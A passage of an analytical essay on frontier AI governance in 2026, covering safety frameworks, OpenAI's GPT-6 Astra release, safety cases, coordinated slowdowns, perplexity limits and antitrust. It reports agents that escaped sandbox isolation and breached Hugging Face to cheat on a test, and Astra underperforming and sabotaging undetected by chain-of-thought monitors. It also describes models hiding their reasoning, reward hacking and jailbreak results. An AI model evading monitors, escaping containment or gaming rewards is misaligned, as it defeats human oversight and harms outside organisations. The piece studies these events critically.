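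| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could improve without waiting for new science. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and Anthropic was the only company to describe a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Even the highest score for analysing risk was low, which is more worrying in one respect, because no company has much for the others to copy.

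Some weaknesses are in the if-then rule itself. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Most used phrases like "may consider" when discussing major steps such as pausing development. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies improving their own practices than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

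The percentages measure companies' written commitments, not their safety. A company that scores 18% might do much more than it has promised, or less. The researchers judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their benchmark also comes from earlier work led by Campos, who co-wrote this study, and another group might weight the criteria differently. But the finding about vague language doesn't depend on the weights, and anyone can check it against the quotations.

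The law may make vague commitments more attractive. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to "consider" a pause faces much less risk of a fine than one that promises to pause when a test score passes 80%.

### GPT-6 Astra: from Critical to release

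OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after declaring that the model had crossed the company's highest capability threshold, which makes the release a good test of such thresholds.

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on a capability threshold before it was sure that its model Astra had crossed it. OpenAI had not finished testing Astra but said it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organizations test the model before release.

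OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The first condition is easier to meet than it was in 2023, when it covered all software projects. The change was sensible because a model could do enormous damage long before it could exploit all software.

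The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra got its own code to run far more often than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used less text. It also found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.

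In the expert-led tests, Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its browser attack began when the browser opened a web page file, then broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it is less clear that a browser and an operating system amount to the "many" systems in OpenAI's threshold, so OpenAI seems to have read the threshold cautiously.

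Some of the delay that followed had another cause, the Hugging Face breach in July, which did not involve Astra. After the breach, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter security requirements, and restarted the largest on 28 August. OpenAI also says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. Because the threshold and the breach both contributed to the delay, nobody can say how long the threshold alone would have delayed Astra.

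OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. This only illustrates why refusals can't be the whole defence, since real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers to catch dangerous requests and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky.

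OpenAI also tested whether Astra might cause harm without a malicious user. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and left other systems nearby as bait, to see whether the models would attack those instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach the bait in 56% of the tests that simulated the hacking benchmark, while Astra never did.

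The threshold led OpenAI to restrict Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, but it released the rest of the model as usual on 3 September. A small group of testers got the dangerous functions first, and more defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards for everyone else to block some legitimate work at first.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. As one safeguard, OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that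 it had mostly instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that without such instructions Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, if a future model hid its abilities without being told to, OpenAI might never learn that the model had crossed a threshold.

### Did the threshold work?

The threshold may have worked even though OpenAI released the model. OpenAI had promised only to have good enough safeguards before releasing a Critical model, not to keep it from the public. Before release, the finding led OpenAI to pause work, improve the model's refusals and restrict its most dangerous functions. A company that released by default might have done some of this anyway, but would have had less reason to do it before launch.

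The weak part of the rule is deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI defined Critical in advance but did not publish the refusal rate that a Critical model would need. If Astra had refused 80% of the jailbreak requests, OpenAI could still have decided that the risk was sufficiently small, and no outsider could have shown that it had broken its rule. OpenAI also ran the main tests, judged the safeguards and made the final decision, even though it had a valuable product to release. The threshold did trigger safety work, but Astra's release provides little evidence that OpenAI would stop a launch if that work fell short. Its later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that it is willing to stop.

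The timing also makes the decision look weaker. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document, mostly written in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI cleared its most dangerous model under the old document. It could hardly have put off every decision until all the revisions were finished, but it could have published the new standard for safeguards before applying any such standard to Astra.

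OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework since. Its safety news page listed nine posts between 7 October and 9 November 2026, including a revised guide to how its models should behave, but no new framework.

Constantin also describes a failure that better definitions of Critical would not have prevented. OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that adds safeguards only when it expects a model to be dangerous will leave some dangerous models unguarded. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) on models at least as capable as Sol. The system checks every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing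 cost, which is expensive for a safeguard, but it gives some protection when forecasts are wrong.

### Safety cases

A capability threshold marks the point at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. A safety case is meant to show that those safeguards are strong enough. The 2024 paper *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines a safety case as a report making a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

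Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments in AI safety cases. A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm if it has one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. OpenAI couldn't make the first argument about Astra's hacking ability after declaring the model Critical. It had to rely on controls, such as classifiers and restricted access, and on tests suggesting that Astra stays within its limits.

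OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. Developers may have only weeks of experience with a new model, compared with the decades engineers have had with jet engines.

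The documents have to cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should check whether models can tell that they are being tested and set levels at which this ability blocks progress. They should also hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that it doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. They should store agents' records where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

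*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, in which they look for holes in the argument and estimate the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice-president, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a flaw that invalidates the case.

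This process is stricter than the one from 2023, when the advisory group could recommend but not block. A single executive with doubts can now stop a training run, and a colleague's job is to supply reasons for doubt. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and an executive who keeps using the veto may not stay a reviewer for long. The vetoes would be more convincing if OpenAI published how often reviewers used them.

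The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment; the Indian Express reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. By that definition, leaving out deployment is odd. It makes more sense if the guidelines are read as a response to the Hugging Face breach, which happened before release. Even if the guidelines had existed in August, they would have governed Astra's training and left the release decision to the Preparedness Framework.

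The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. Its Control Room system gives each task an identifier and can stop it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the models are blocked until it works again, a setting that OpenAI applied to frontier research first. OpenAI can therefore stop a task in practice when it lacks approval, which most published frameworks do not achieve.

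Outsiders have also begun to test some of the claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

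Apollo's last claim may be the hardest to support, given what OpenAI found about Astra. The claim also matters for the shared thresholds that OpenAI proposed two weeks later in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first threshold depends on monitoring, and OpenAI admits that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It found that Astra was harder to monitor but still released it in September, partly because the model seemed better behaved than its predecessor. Under the proposed standard, good behaviour would not be enough if developers could no longer check it.

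## The case for slowing only together with rivals

If one developer halts alone, its rivals can keep training, catch up and release their own models. If those rivals are less careful, the halt may leave them in control of the most capable model. People who accept this argument think a company's duty to halt depends on what its competitors will do, so they want limits that all the leading developers adopt together.

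The argument holds only if those competitors are close enough behind to benefit from the halt, less careful than the company that stopped, and unwilling to slow down in response. The safety work the company does during the halt must also be worth less than the influence it loses. Any of these conditions could be false, and a company is badly placed to judge how careful its rivals are. If two companies each think the other is reckless, both will conclude they should keep going.

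### How company policies treat rivals

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The promise doesn't apply to careless rivals, and OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough to qualify. OpenAI's thinking seems to have changed since. In November 2026 it wrote that it wanted an industry in which many companies can succeed, not a race with a single winner.

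Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

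This makes some sense, because if criminals can already get a dangerous ability from one company, a second company prevents little by withholding it. But staying more protective than a careless rival is a low bar. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 50%. The clause would let OpenAI drop to 60%, as long as it judged that the overall risk had barely changed. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to improve its safeguards when a rival's are better.

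The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran the safeguards it had ready. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

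Anthropic can therefore keep training without adequate safeguards as long as a competitor is close. If two leading companies had this policy and neither had a significant lead, the policy would never require either to pause, even if both wanted to. Such a policy needs a way for both companies to stop at the same time, which version 3 can't provide by itself.

### Proposals to slow down together

Three months after its 2023 statement on continuous deployment, OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. An international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would inspect the largest projects. OpenAI didn't say what the yearly rate should be or how to measure it.

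*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a more detailed scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the others, who pause related work too. The developers then study the dangerous capability, take precautions, and resume once the work meets agreed safety thresholds.

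Under this scheme, a company that finds something dangerous in its own model doesn't lose ground by saying so, because its rivals stop as well. A company that never looks for dangers has nothing to report, though, so the scheme relies on everyone testing honestly. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions with increasing amounts of outside control:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
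- Developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions.
- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause when a model fails.

The idea of competitors agreeing to slow down together became more prominent in 2026. In July, employees of AI developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and describes the labs themselves as its signatories. Whether employees or labs signed matters because employees can ask their companies to slow down but can't commit them to it.

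In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a position between lone and joint slowdowns. He published the essay on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. On this view, each company should be careful now rather than wait for an agreement.

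Six days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough, because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and a swarm of agents had carried out the Hugging Face breach. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

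His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the other two need partners.

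Amodei also answered the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time gained by slowing down. He agrees that this was a good objection in 2023, when studying a model for signs of deception was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is also a reason for one company to slow down alone, if it spends the time on research that it shares.

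In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulating the AI industry but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. This is a strong reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the limits, though it doesn't show that the limits would be bad.

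### The November proposals

Amodei moved towards that position on 30 November, when he asked Congress for a law covering only frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would require companies to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power but gives no values for them.

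He would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and the agency could extend it. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. It makes sense for Anthropic to wait longer if its rivals must too, but the gap of at least 46 days also gives a rough idea of how much caution it thinks it can't exercise alone.

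Anthropic took one larger step alone when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes measures like this as experiments, not permanent commitments, so rivals can't count on them when planning their own slowdowns.

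Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their post on shared standards the same day. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, because even a well-intentioned system might be beyond human control if nobody can understand it. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They also want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, under common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. The post doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, as the Greek outlet Infocom points out, whereas Amodei has named an enforcer.

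Some politicians want more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi points out that the first reason seems to concern a pause by American companies that China doesn't join, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If Amodei would still say no, rivals aren't his main reason for opposing a pause, and no agreement with them would change his mind.

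China complicates any of these agreements because American companies that slow down together could lose ground to Chinese developers, just as one company that slows down alone could lose ground to its rivals. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Chinese state media see this as a reason for distrust. China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The export controls might make a joint American slowdown safer, but they probably also make a wider agreement with China harder to reach.

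### What a perplexity limit would measure

A joint limit needs a measure that every company can use. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it hasn't seen. For every token in the test text, testers look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They take the logarithm of each probability, average them, and reverse the sign:

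log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. Suppose a test text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.69, so the log-perplexity is about 0.92. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to that power, or about 2.5. Roughly, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

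Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its published values convert as follows.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token (geometric mean) | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A later model: groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
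| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Expected: further "transformative capabilities" of an unknown kind |

For GPT-3.5, the conversion is e^0.99 ≈ 2.69, and for the model that began solving open problems it is e^0.76 ≈ 2.14. This difference compounds with each token, so over 100 tokens the later model would typically give the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher (e^(0.23 × 100) ≈ 10^10).

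Pachocki also describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. At 0.99, an ideal compressor would need about 1.43 bits per token, compared with 1.10 bits at 0.76.

Pachocki thinks perplexity will stay informative longer than ordinary benchmarks, which models soon outgrow. Giving GPT-2 a modern hacking test would make little sense, but testers can measure how well any language model predicts text. Perplexity also captures improvements in methods that a cap on computing power would miss. This matters to him because he expects that AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than research on monitoring can keep up. Models went from making little progress on mathematicians' open problems to solving one after another, and he thinks the same could happen in AI research.

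He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity, combined with other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Developers could then move on to the next limit.

Suppose they set the first limit at 0.70. A company with a model at 0.76 could keep improving it for a while but would have to stop before 0.70 unless the new monitor was ready. The company might not even need to train the model to find out where it would land. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it had predicted that model's final log-perplexity on its own code from much smaller training runs. A perplexity limit could therefore stop a training run before it starts, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model. (The 0.70 is only an illustration. Pachocki set no first limit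 or date, as PYMNTS reports.)

### Problems with the measure

Pachocki admits that scores from different developers are hard to compare. OpenAI's values come from its internal code, which outsiders can't use to check them. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.00. Multiplying tokens by score gives 200 for both, so they predict the file equally well, but the first looks much better. Dividing that total by the number of bytes instead of tokens would fix this, and both models would score about 0.29 bits per byte.

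Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models directly when they cooperate. Zvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft used OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's permission, and its model happens to divide text the same way as OpenAI's. Suleyman called this a special case and said the industry would need other test sets.

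The second big gap in a perplexity limit is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Zvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have let through most of the progress in between, including the reasoning models. A perplexity limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into the kinds of training it misses.

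This is why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, and the combination would matter more than the perplexity value. A limit on perplexity alone would have looked fairly strict in 2026, when pretraining was improving quickly again, but nearly useless in the two years before.

Developers also can't tell from perplexity which abilities a model will have. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance what would appear at each level. Zvi doubts that the better score caused the sudden success in mathematics, since many things about the models were improving at once. If perplexity and ability are only loosely linked, a limit at 0.70 could come after a dangerous ability has appeared, or hold back a harmless model. Nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects small improvements in the score to bring larger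 jumps in ability near that minimum, so developers would have to set limits closer and closer together without knowing how close.

A limit would give companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. For example, a company could leave code that would help its model on the test out of the training data, then train on it after the measurement. An honest comparison therefore needs somebody who can see the training data and test the model independently. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, citing Reuters, says the proposal doesn't name a verifier, define the milestone or explain how to measure it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do the checking, but the two companies would first have to agree on what to check. According to Zvi, Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities and hasn't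 named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

Publishing the numbers may be awkward for Anthropic too. It sold shares to the public in November, and Zvi thinks securities law could make it risky to release the numbers before its quiet period ends on 14 December. He also reports that the company told investors in its prospectus that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

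### Whether rivals may legally agree to slow down

American competition law may forbid the agreements this position depends on. The Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as deals to fix prices or cut output, as illegal whatever their justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could describe a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A law that protects some joint research between companies would cover only part of such a slowdown.

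A safety motive might not do much to protect a pact from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because courts applying the rule of reason consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. AI developers could argue that they would still compete on price, quality and everything below the limit. But a pact whose stated purpose is to relieve "competitive pressure" looks uncomfortably similar to the engineers' ban.

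Felstead (2026) raised this legal problem in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* By 20 September, four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. According to Tom's Hardware, the subscribers accept that AI development should slow down for safety but object to companies arranging it privately.

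Altman's remark is easier to defend than it sounds. The Sherman Act's ban covers agreements, so each company can still decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes that others will follow. A conditional promise, such as "we'll stop at 0.70 if you do", is legally risky because accepting it creates an agreement. But a company that won't slow down alone needs that kind of promise.

Government could remove much of the antitrust risk. Lawfare published a proposal for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies share test results, but it wouldn't necessarily protect an agreement to cap their models' capabilities. A law imposing the cap on every company would be safer, because obeying the same law isn't an agreement between companies. Such a law is the fourth version of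 Alaga and Schuett's scheme and roughly what Amodei now wants from Congress, though it would take time to pass.

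## The case for stopping training as well as release

A developer that cancels a release still has the model. Its staff keep testing the model and using it at work, thieves may copy its weights, and it can help write the code for its successor. People who want to stop training as well as releases think these dangers begin as soon as a sufficiently capable model exists, so a decision made just before launch comes too late.

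### Calls to stop training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the strictest position. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Soares and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Developers shape a model's goals only indirectly, by adjusting billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. The differences might show only once the system could do things that were impossible for it in training, and by then it might also be able to stop people from correcting it. This could happen even if the model were never released, so MIRI wants an international agreement that limits the size of training runs and tracks the chips they need.

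The book's certainty is its weakest part. Developers who find bad goals in weaker models may learn how to prevent them in stronger ones, and Amodei believes companies can build powerful AI safely. But a reader who doubts that everyone would die can still think that halting releases alone isn't enough, because a model can do damage inside a laboratory without being superintelligent.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. Because the ban covers development, a company couldn't comply by building superintelligence and keeping it private. But the statement doesn't specify which training runs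 should stop today. Developers can't know exactly what a run will produce, so a ban would have to stop some runs well short of superintelligence. The signatories may disagree about how far short.

On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought they could fix the safety problems, while others wanted training halted. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes one researcher who expects that models smarter than people will "be able to trick us successfully".

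Part of their worry is about training itself. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* explains that more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Some of the most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. If more training makes both problems worse, a company that stops releasing models but keeps training them is still adding to the danger.

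Anonymous sources can't show how common this opinion is, but they have seen models that outsiders haven't, and some of their colleagues have expressed similar fears under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Another researcher, quoted by Fortune (2026), said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, even though nobody has a reliable way to make the models behave as people intend.

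### Breaches during tests and training

Three sets of incidents in 2026 gave this view evidence it had lacked. In July, OpenAI was running agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, through an internal test of hacking ability. The agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and later into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of this, so no decision about releases could have prevented it.

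The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, according to 日本時事新聞. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, another research organization, independently investigated the breach. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, IBTimes UK reports. Cheating on a test is very different from trying to harm people, but it still led to a breach at Hugging Face.

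OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The internal service that the agents were misusing failed on 4 July, and staff began treating the failure as a security incident the next day. By OpenAI's account, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

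When OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, it wrote that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. This is the company's own judgment after the event, and it suits a company that sells those products. But if it is right, OpenAI's models were under weaker control in its own laboratory than they would have been with customers.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests, with some breaches dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. People bear more of the blame here than in OpenAI's incident because the tests were set up wrongly, but internal testing looks no safer for that, since people will misconfigure tests again. Both companies paused some evaluations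 while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got onto the internet during training. While working on a task that involved searching for information, it found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports.

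Although a question to a chatbot is a trivial harm, the incident matters because OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its isolation and had restarted its largest training run only about three weeks earlier. The company noticed much faster than in July. Business Today reports that OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a new incident, since OpenAI built the monitoring knowing what had happened, but the September alert shows that it can detect a new incident too.

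Staff took longer to act on the September alert than the monitoring took to raise it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, said staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. Either the September alert had a lower priority or the staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI's Control Room can cut a model off in 35 seconds, but only once a person or an automated system gives the order.

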